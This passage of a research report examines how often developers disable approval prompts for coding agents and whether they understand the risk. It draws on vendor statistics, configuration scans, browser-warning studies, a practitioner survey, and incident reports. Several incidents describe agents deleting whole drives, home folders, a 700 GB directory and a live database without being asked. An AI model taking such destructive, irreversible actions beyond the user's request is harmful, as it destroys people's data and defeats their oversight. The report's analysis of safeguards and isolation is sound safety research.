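The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. Suppose one developer runs 30 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, and nine others run 10 each and never use it. Bypass mode then accounts for 25% of sessions, although only 10% of the developers use it. The share would also be 25% if every developer used the mode in one session out of four.

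The figure leaves out scripted runs and sessions that users switched to bypass mode partway through, so it may well understate unsupervised work. It also doesn't separate sessions in a well-built container from those on a laptop with many stored passwords.

Anthropic reports that by June, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless test command counts the same as someone who works in bypass mode all year. Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for the two, so the share who had ever used bypass mode could be anything up to 62%.

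Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which can run almost anything. If those are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote a broad one. They could also be shares of the people who wrote rules, in which case about 24% of active users had a broad one.

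These percentages can't be added together, because the same person may appear in all of them.

The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. That is fast, especially as auto mode had been available since March to anyone who wanted fewer prompts. Some growth is expected, because a user needs to write only one rule to count and a saved rule stays until someone deletes it.

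### The cheaper route

To enter bypass mode for the first time, a user has to start Claude Code with the right option and accept a warning, but they can create a broad allow rule from an approval prompt already on the screen. The security company UpGuard (2026) explains that when the agent repeats similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover similar but not identical commands. The rule can allow Python to run any script, or a download command to fetch any web address, so a user who only wanted to stop being asked about one script can end up allowing every script.

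Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had the broad Python rules mentioned earlier. They also found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`. Under that configuration, the agent needed approval for most steps outside its sandbox, but it could start a second agent without approval, and that second agent ran with no sandbox or approval prompts.

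None of this proves that gates push people towards allow rules. Someone who saves an allow rule for Python may never have considered bypass mode, and irritation with prompts could lead people to use either one. To show that gates cause a shift, a vendor would have to change the gate and measure the use of both bypass mode and allow rules.

A vendor that tracks only bypass mode use can overestimate how much a harder gate reduces risk. Suppose the gate cut bypass mode from 25% of all sessions to 15%, and the other 10% moved to Manual mode with a rule allowing all Python commands. The vendor could report a 40% drop in bypass use, but the agent could still do most of what it did before in the sessions that moved. Users would see prompts for other commands, which is some improvement.

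### Why public configuration files give lower figures

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) examined 2,660 public code repositories that each contained at least two kinds of agent configuration, such as tool servers and saved instructions. It found broad permission to execute commands in 67 (2.5%). That is far below Anthropic's figure, but the two studies counted different things.

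| Source | Unit | Share with a broad execution rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Active command-line users | About 48%, or 24% on the narrower reading |
| UpGuard, January 2026 | Personal Claude Code settings files found in public repositories | 14.5% for Python, 14.4% for Node, 2.6% for the shell itself |
| Kapner and colleagues, September 2026 | Public repositories with agent configuration | 2.5% |
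| Kapner and colleagues, same scan | Those repositories that contained hooks or settings | 12.6% |

Only 533 of the 2,660 repositories in the Kapner scan contained hooks or settings files, where such a rule would go. Among those 533, the share with such a rule rises to 12.6%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from counting projects instead of people. A developer with ten projects and a Python rule in one of them counts fully in Anthropic's figure, but a scan would find the rule in only one project out of ten. If the rule is in the settings file in the developer's home folder, it covers all ten projects, but a scan of those projects would miss it. Teams may also be more careful with a settings file that colleagues will see. Broad rules were more common in UpGuard's 18,470 files, perhaps because these were personal files, which developers usually keep out of shared repositories.

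UpGuard doesn't say how many files had both a Python and a Node rule, so the share with at least one of the three rules in the table could be anywhere from 14.5% to 31.5%.

Both samples are also unusual. Kapner and colleagues found their repositories partly through topic labels and public lists, which favour people who advertise their agent set-ups. UpGuard's files came from developers who had published them, which most people don't do.

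Scans can also misclassify what a rule permits. In UpGuard's scan, 29% of files allowed `find`, a file-search command that UpGuard treated as dangerous because it can run other commands. Kapner and colleagues made the same assumption at first, but removed 62 findings after learning from Anthropic's documentation that a broad `find` rule doesn't auto-approve the forms that run commands or delete files. Even a correctly classified rule may have no effect if the user hasn't trusted the project or an administrator has overridden it.

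Only 1.1% of the files UpGuard examined contained any rule blocking a command, while 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking. This is UpGuard's most worrying result about who is informed, because blocking rules are one of the few protections that still apply in bypass mode. Some of these developers may have kept such rules in another settings file, but it seems unlikely that most did.

Neither scan measures bypass mode. A launch option typed at the command line leaves nothing in the repository, and Kapner and colleagues excluded the project-level setting because Claude Code no longer applies it. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, suggest using permission settings to compare closely supervised projects with more autonomous ones, but warn that the traces agents leave are partial and change quickly.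 The comparison could class a project as closely supervised even if its developer types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` every morning.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best data on who uses auto-approve. It covers interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

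Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent and move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also notes that Manual mode was the default, so part of the rise in auto-approve use may just reflect users taking time to change the setting.

The pattern fits the earlier prediction that a one-time gate turns away light users first. But a similar pattern could appear if the gate had no effect and people wanted to give the agent more autonomy the longer they used it.

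Users who reached 750 sessions are also not typical. The study appeared on 18 February 2026, five months after the earliest users in it signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. Many of the newer users joined in a later wave, as Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February.

This means that auto-approve could plausibly become more common with experience because less keen users leave, not because users learn. For example, 100 new users might include 20 who always auto-approve and 80 who never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, auto-approve rises from 20% of sessions to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Auto-approve might also cause the high session counts, since a developer who doesn't have to answer prompts can run several sessions at once.

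To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session and compare the early habits of those who stayed and those who left. Its article instead reports averages for the users who had reached each session count.

Habituation makes the rise in interruptions harder to explain, because experienced users who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. But a user in Manual mode can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while a user in auto-approve has to interrupt it, so switching modes would by itself account for some of the rise.

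How much of it could the change of mode explain? Suppose the interruption rate depended only on the mode, with auto-approve in 20% of turns at first and 40% later. To get from 5% to 9% overall, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in Manual mode and 21% in auto-approve:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely, so experienced users probably differ in some other way too. They may watch more closely, or give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, which Anthropic also mentions. Anthropic could check this by publishing interruption rates for each mode.

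Users' reasons for interrupting an agent are weak evidence that they understand its safety risks. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were doing something valuable by checking whether the work was going well, but someone can do that for months without knowing which credentials the agent could find on the machine. Even a user who is watching can't interrupt an irreversible command in time if it finishes in a second.

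Habituation to prompts could still be part of the reason people turn them off, and approval rates offer weak evidence of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites an earlier figure of 93% of Claude Code prompts approved, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users may have grown careless, but better models that propose fewer bad commands would have the same effect. Approval rates broken down by user experience would be more useful than either overall rate.

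The data suggest that experienced users of auto-approve haven't all stopped paying attention, but they don't show that these users understand the mode better than beginners do. Anyone who reached 750 sessions was exceptionally active, so selection probably accounts for a good part of the rise.

### Skill at the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring users' knowledge. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or it tended to correct them.

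Each user message set off about 5 agent actions in a typical novice session and about 12 in a typical expert session. Some of this gap comes from experts doing different work. After accounting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

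The study doesn't report which mode anyone chose, so it doesn't show that experts prefer auto-approve. A user in Manual mode can send one detailed message and then approve all 12 actions by hand. Experts may get longer chains of actions simply because they write better instructions.

The ratings also describe skill at the specific task. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but rates as an expert in a session because they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. That accountant may still not know that a short list of allow rules won't restrict the agent in bypass mode.

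One result makes the departure explanation more plausible. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. People who often fail are presumably less likely to reach their 750th session, though someone can give up on a session without giving up on Claude Code.

Anthropic has both the ratings and the permission modes, so it could compare them directly. This would show only whether skilled people choose bypass mode more often. Finding out whether they understand it would require asking them.

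### Browser warnings on a large scale

Browser makers have published much more detailed data on who goes past a warning. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in mid-2013. Users went past 33.0% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's. Firefox required three clicks and Chrome required one, so at first sight the extra clicks seem to have roughly halved the rate.

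The drop-out at each step suggests otherwise. Firefox's final pop-up turned back only about 15% of the people who reached it. If 33 of every 100 warnings ended with the user on the website, then about 39 users reached the pop-up, about 6 turned back there, and 61 had already left. Akhawe and Felt couldn't see how many left between the first click and the second. In the later Chrome experiment, however, 98% of those who made the first click also made the second, so nearly all of the 61 probably left before the first click, without having experienced the extra steps.

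Firefox and Chrome also warned users about sites that spread malware or steal passwords (phishing). Chrome's warnings took more steps to bypass than Firefox's, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often.

| Warning | Clicks to proceed | Went past it, main group | Linux users | Users of nightly test versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 1 | 7.2% | 18.2% | 7.1% |
| Chrome, malware | 2 | 23.2% | 13.9% | 54.8% |
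| Firefox, phishing | 1 | 9.1% | 34.8% | 25.9% |
| Chrome, phishing | 2 | 18.0% | 31.0% | 20.4% |
| Firefox, certificate | 3 | 33.0% | 58.7% | 43.0% |
| Chrome, certificate | 1 | 70.2% | 64.2% | 74.0% |

The main group used each browser's standard version, except for Firefox's certificate warning, where it used a beta version.

Several other differences between the browsers could explain the certificate gap. Chrome didn't let users proceed on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, while Firefox usually did. If people are more careful on such sites, including them would lower Firefox's rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the gap's 37 percentage points.

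Firefox also remembered a user's decision, but Chrome asked on every visit, so repeat visits could raise Chrome's rate even if people behaved the same way in both. The browsers may have attracted different kinds of people, and the data come only from users who agreed to share them.

To isolate the effect of design, Felt and colleagues showed a copy of Firefox's warning to randomly chosen Chrome users. Of these users, 56.1% went past it, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. After adding an estimate for Firefox's final pop-up, which the copy lacked, they concluded that design explained between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Comparing two agent tools with different gates would also make it hard to isolate the effect of design. If Cursor users chose Run Everything more often than Claude Code users chose bypass mode, the missing dialog in Cursor would be only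 one of many possible reasons.

The Linux and nightly columns matter most for selection because both groups are probably more technical than average. They clicked through some types of warning more often than other users, but not all types, and the 58.7% for Firefox on Linux comes from just 58 warnings. Linux users had some reason to worry less about malware, which mostly targeted other systems, but Linux does not protect against phishing, and nearly all phishing warnings were correct. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical users may feel more confident, be curious about a blocked site, or find warnings patronising.

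Developers who reach a bypass-mode gate are more like these users than the general public, so their technical skill doesn't guarantee that they will heed a warning.

People who went past Chrome's certificate warning decided faster than those who left. Nearly half (47%) of them decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took 3.5 seconds. Some may have seen the warning for that site many times. Users clicked "Help me understand" to read more on only 1.6% of Chrome's warnings.

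Some users who continued were still cautious. Firefox's final pop-up had a box, ticked by default, that made the exception permanent, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time. A similar box on Claude Code's bypass warning could let users accept for one session only, which would give cautious users a middle option and Anthropic some evidence of who they are.

### When vendors changed the friction

A sudden change to an agent gate is the best substitute for an experiment on one, and VS Code made such a change in September 2025. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), users had been turning on global auto-approve "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", and some had wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands. The new version gave the setting a clearer name and showed a "deservedly scary-looking warning" on first use. It also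 didn't carry over the old choice, so users who had turned the setting on had to turn it on again to keep using it.

The release notes don't give the number of previous users who turned auto-approve back on or the number who backed out at the warning. Microsoft could have counted both, and the figures would have been very informative. The notes also give no data to support the claim that users weren't thinking enough.

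Even with those numbers, a fall in use would be hard to interpret. Some people would have left the setting off because they had never needed it, some because the warning frightened them, and some because they hadn't noticed the reset. The same release also made it easier to save an auto-approve rule for a terminal command directly from the chat, so others may have used those rules instead. Comparing the number of saved rules before and after the release would help to separate these groups.

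Six months later, in March, GitHub (2026) announced a change that reduced the friction again. VS Code users could now turn global auto-approve on or off by typing `/autoApprove` or `/yolo` in the chat. GitHub recommended combining auto-approve with a sandbox for terminal commands. The announcement has no usage figures either.

In 2026, classifier-reviewed modes gave users another alternative to bypass mode but did not change the gate in front of it. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that Auto-review accounted for a majority of the tokens (units of text) that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI, and that its sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in Default mode. A few people running long jobs can use a lot of tokens, so the token share doesn't show that most staff had switched. It also doesn't show whether those who switched came from Default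 mode or from Full Access.

The company accounts in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) give some idea of who switched to auto mode, though Anthropic published them to promote the feature, so they aren't a fair sample. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, considered bypass mode too risky to approve, so an engineer there, Kai Zhou, started building a substitute in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He was determined to avoid prompts and well informed about the risk, and he dropped the project when auto mode arrived.

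Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, chose auto mode because he wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to planted instructions. For sensitive work on live systems, he goes back to checking each action by hand. Classifying each person as either an auto-approve user or not would miss this switching, even though an informed user would ideally match the mode to the task.

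At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, administrators made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so that figure doesn't show how many would have chosen the mode themselves.

Gusto also found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial by the classifier. Anthropic calls this evidence that auto mode has a real effect, but the figure doesn't show how many denials were correct.

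Anthropic has also compared outcomes in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional, so its users may have been more careful or had different work. The result also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. If auto mode sessions were flagged three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode across all sessions. Anthropic gives no figure for bypass mode, which would be needed to judge that mode's gate.

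Among Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but this may be because the most productive developers adopted it first. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That measures how much auto mode reduces prompts, but not how many people switched to it from bypass mode.

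The change of default in August offers a better test, because individual and Team plans got it about six weeks before Enterprise and cloud customers. If use of bypass mode fell faster on individual and Team plans during those weeks, the new default would be the likely cause. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published before-and-after figures for either group.

Anthropic made bypass users a one-time offer to switch to auto mode. The share who accepted would give a rough idea of how many had only wanted fewer prompts and how many wanted no checks at all, but Anthropic hasn't released that number either.

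## What users say, and what accident reports add

Researchers have to ask people why they turn off approval prompts and what they expect to happen afterwards, because usage counts can't show either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns held more widely. Of those, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

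### What practitioners report

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time | 22.4% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| They are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

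The shares overlap because respondents could choose more than one answer.

About as many respondents approve by default (22) as refuse blanket permission (24). A gate on bypass mode probably makes no difference to people who want the agent to ask each time, since they wouldn't use the mode anyway. It matters more for people who approve by default, because they already get little protection from prompts and so have little to lose by turning them off. But Salerno and colleagues didn't report which mode respondents used, so the survey doesn't show whether default approvers go on to bypass mode.

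Two of the interviewees bypass permissions. P17, a senior practitioner with six to ten years' experience, dislikes having to click something "every 10 seconds". P17 hopes for the best while the agent runs, and finds it hard to work out afterwards what it did. P03 worried about permissions at first, but got used to seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". P03 also loses track of what the agent is doing once the prompts are off, but relies on a sandbox to contain it, whereas P17 described nothing that would limit the damage.

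The 82.2% figure measures when people feel more comfortable granting permission, not how many set up a container. In the survey, 50.5% of respondents said they set limits before the agent starts, but these could include written instructions, which an agent may ignore.

Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents, 24.3% partially and 0.9% not at all. In the interviews, almost half described partial or no understanding. The two groups may have differed, but the method probably mattered too, because respondents could tick "full understanding" without explaining it, while an interviewer could ask what the agent does behind the scenes.

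The survey answers themselves suggest some overconfidence. Of the 115 respondents, 84 claimed full understanding and 72 had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it reported, so at least 41 must have said both. Someone can understand how a tool works and still distrust its reports, but the overlap makes "full understanding" a weak guide to whether a person would be informed about bypass mode. A better survey would also include factual questions about the mode.

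### People the survey may have missed

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. In this survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked just 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. The testers were different people doing somebody else's work, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about the survey figures. Salerno and colleagues also suspect that more than a third of people have grown careless.

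The study recruited participants through professional contacts, Reddit communities, LinkedIn, Bluesky and Mastodon, and did not pay them. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part. Thirteen of the 18 interviewees worked for companies with more than 500 employees, where an administrator may have chosen some settings for them. The study also excluded people who don't work in software, although they use these agents too.

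The survey's screening question may have removed some of the most relevant users. It asked whether respondents had noticed agents requesting permission, and the eight who answered "no" skipped the permission questions and went straight to the end. Some of them may have used a tool that rarely prompts, but others may have run Claude Code in bypass mode since their first day.

### What 290 public reports can and can't show

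Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent tools. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

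Auto-approval was a cause in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), but not every report describes an accident. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. One is a complaint that Claude Code kept prompting after the user had turned on bypass mode. Most reports also have several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 and failures in the surrounding tool to 218, so auto-approval often let another error through.

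Even if all 290 were accidents, they wouldn't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ran safely in each mode. Suppose 80 happened under auto-approve and 210 didn't. The relative risk then depends entirely on how common auto-approve was:

| Auto-approve's share of all sessions | Accident rate compared with other sessions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as high |
| 25% | 1.1 times as high |
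| 50% | 0.4 times as high |

By Anthropic's figure, bypass mode accounted for 25% of interactive sessions in June 2026. That figure covers only one tool, one month and one kind of auto-approve, so it doesn't show that auto-approve is almost harmless.

People also choose which accidents to report. Someone who lost files in bypass mode may keep quiet because they expect strangers to blame them, or may post about it and then regret it. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, from September 2026, reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the developer has since deleted the Reddit post the story was based on. Dramatic accidents can also get too much weight. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates, but two entries on their list appear to describe the same wiped hard drive.

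The reports are more useful for showing what a warning ought to mention. Of the 207 accidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved a permanent loss. A warning should therefore tell users who expect only a few bad edits, which version control can undo, that the harm can extend beyond the project folder and be permanent.

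### What the warnings had said before the accident

In late 2025, a Greek photographer who asked reporters to call him Tassos M. was using Antigravity, Google's agent-based programming tool, to build a program that would sort his photos by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's cache but instead deleted the contents of his whole D: drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He had most of the files on another drive.

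Tassos had chosen Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. The name suggests speed rather than danger, and The Register doesn't mention any warning. He isn't a developer and knew only a little about web programming. He accepted some responsibility, but blamed Google for "designing a system with zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". So he seems to have expected something to stop a command like this one even in Turbo mode.

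When people criticised his choice of mode, he replied that if there was any chance of such a catastrophic mistake, "the only option should be OFF" (PiunikaWeb, 2025). In other words, he took Google's decision to offer the mode as a sign that it was reasonably safe. Other users may well assume the same, and a gate that doesn't name the harm won't correct them.

Later records can completely hide a user's choice to switch off approval prompts. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the agent as "bypassing safeguards", so a reader wouldn't guess that the user had switched off the prompts himself.

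Some Codex users had a clearer warning. Willison (2026) quotes a July statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access and was running without a sandbox or Auto-review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the variable that stores the home folder's location, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

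In the ChatGPT desktop app, the text beside the Full access switch mentions data loss, so anyone who used that switch and read the current text had been warned of it. The command-line name `danger-full-access` gives only a general warning, and the alias `--yolo` gives none. Sottiaux's statement doesn't distinguish between these routes, so we can't tell from it whether the clearer warning helped. A sandbox limited to the project would have blocked the deletion regardless of the warning.

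Claude Code deleted a Mac user's home folder in December 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces the command, which was meant to remove three project folders but also listed the home folder. In tamnd's thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter quoted the user as saying he had long used "yolo mode", though others doubted that the accident had happened. If he entered bypass mode in the usual way, he had typed "dangerously" and probably accepted responsibility for the agent's actions. Those steps would have warned him of a risk, but not that a routine cleanup could erase his personal files. Claude Code now prompts users before the most destructive deletions, which can help even those who ignored every warning when turning on bypass mode.

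People who use agents often can suffer these losses too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an August 2026 accident involving Sebastien Guillemot, who often works with agents. He had asked Claude for a script to keep each agent's temporary files in its own folder and clean them up afterwards. Claude suggested extra logic to avoid deleting files still in use, but he found the resulting code too complicated. A test of the script then deleted 700 GB of his data, including a week's work.

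### The case for turning prompts off

Some users pass the gate because they think approval prompts make them less safe. Fisher describes how this happens in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*. Claude asks to write a script, which seems harmless, so the user approves. It asks to run the script, finds a bug, edits the script and asks to run it again. Eventually the user stops reading the requests because the last ten were fine. The user is then effectively in bypass mode, but still has to sit at the keyboard and click. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that runtime approval turns users into "OK-button machines".

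Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, would treat an agent like a new employee. A company gives an employee an account with limited rights, and each service checks what that account may do, instead of someone reading every script the employee writes. Unlike human reviewers, these checks aren't subject to fatigue. Fisher imagines two colleagues, Bob, who approves each action, and Alice, who uses bypass mode, and he worries more about Bob. He reasons that if Bob is afraid to turn off the prompts, Bob's machine must hold credentials that he doesn't trust the agent with, and sooner or later Bob will approve the wrong thing.

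This is a good argument for limiting credentials, but the comparison changes two things at once. Alice has limited credentials as well as no prompts. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, that limited credentials would stop 90, and that a person would catch 14% of the rest, roughly as Anthropic's testers did:

| | Full credentials | Limited credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | 86 get through (Bob) | About 9 get through |
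| Bypass mode | 100 get through | 10 get through (Alice) |

Alice is much safer than Bob in this example, but almost entirely because of her credentials. Turning off the prompts makes her very slightly less safe. It may still be worth it for the time she saves.

The weakest step in Fisher's argument is the claim that bypass mode "forces you" to set up proper permissions. A user can pass all of Claude Code's gates while the password to a live database is still on their laptop. In a version of the post dated 11 May, Fisher acknowledges that the agent could do "real damage" with database credentials stored in a project.

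Limited credentials also protect only online services, not the user's own machine. They wouldn't have saved Tassos's drive or the Mac user's home folder, which needed a sandbox or a backup. A sandbox won't protect a service that the agent can reach from inside it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that allowed changes to live systems during a development task. A user who wants to work safely without prompts needs to limit the agent's access to both the machine and online services.

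With both limits in place, little disagreement remains. Even Anthropic, which calls bypass mode "unsafe in most situations", accepts it in an isolated environment. The practical question is whether people who turn off prompts isolate the agent.

### How many isolate the agent?

The forum post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* argues that many users don't isolate their agents. Its author noticed that even people who work on or worry about AI safety often let coding agents run "completely unrestricted". A common excuse is that nothing catastrophic has happened yet. The author accepts that today's models may be safe enough, but expects later ones to be more dangerous and wants users to decide in advance where they would stop. If people who think about AI risk skip isolation, others probably do too, though the post is one person's impression of the people around them.

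Isolation can also be a nuisance. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking tests, builds and access to graphics processors. Some tools then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off. Users can also turn off narrower protections. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

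There seems to be no published figure for the share of bypass users who isolate the agent. Neither the practitioner survey nor Anthropic's session count measures it. The accidents show that some people run without isolation, but not how many. Since Claude Code already looks for a recognised sandbox when someone starts it as root, Anthropic could perhaps record the result for every bypass session and publish the share.

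Some users do take isolation seriously. One commenter in tamnd's thread had written a tool that runs agents in a container with access only to the current folder. That protects the rest of the machine, but the agent can still ruin the project in that folder.

Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS to deal with that remaining risk. It holds back the agent's file changes until the user reviews and accepts them, and it asks permission when the agent tries to open something sensitive. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed less input from the user than the ordinary set-up and had the same 99% success rate. If tools like this become common, users will have an option between approving every command and checking nothing.

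### Informed, determined, both or neither

Fisher and the two interviewees who bypass prompts all wanted to get past the gate, but other users can do so with little intent. A training page for beginners, also called *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, includes the option in the launch command on the first day. It explains that the name is alarming on purpose, then reassures learners that the option does not skip reviews of code edits. This is wrong, because bypass mode lets nearly all edits through without a prompt. Learners who follow the page turn on the mode by copying a command, with a false belief about what it permits.

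P12, an interviewee at the other extreme, reads each request despite finding it "exhausting". P12 keeps backups, prefers to do risky deletions personally, and became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Such a user may understand the danger well without ever seeing a bypass warning.

The table sorts these people by the definitions at the start of this report. The judgments are rough, since nobody tested what they knew.

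| User | Informed? | Determined? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Mostly | Yes | Explains what the mode permits and limits the agent's credentials, but says little about local files |
| P03 | Partly | Yes | Relies on a sandbox, but loses track of the agent once the prompts are off |
| P17 | Probably not | Yes | Knows that something could go wrong, but describes no limit on the damage |
| P12 | Probably | No | Prepares for mistakes and puts up with the prompts |
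| Tassos M | No | No sign of it | Expected the tool to block catastrophic commands |
| Learners who follow the training page | No | No | Copy the command and learn the wrong limits |

These people are included because they wrote about their habits, agreed to an interview or had an accident, so the table can't show how common each type is. It does suggest that making the launch option longer would achieve little, since P17 would probably put up with it and the learners would copy it. A launch command that started the agent in a container, as Docker's does, would protect them better.
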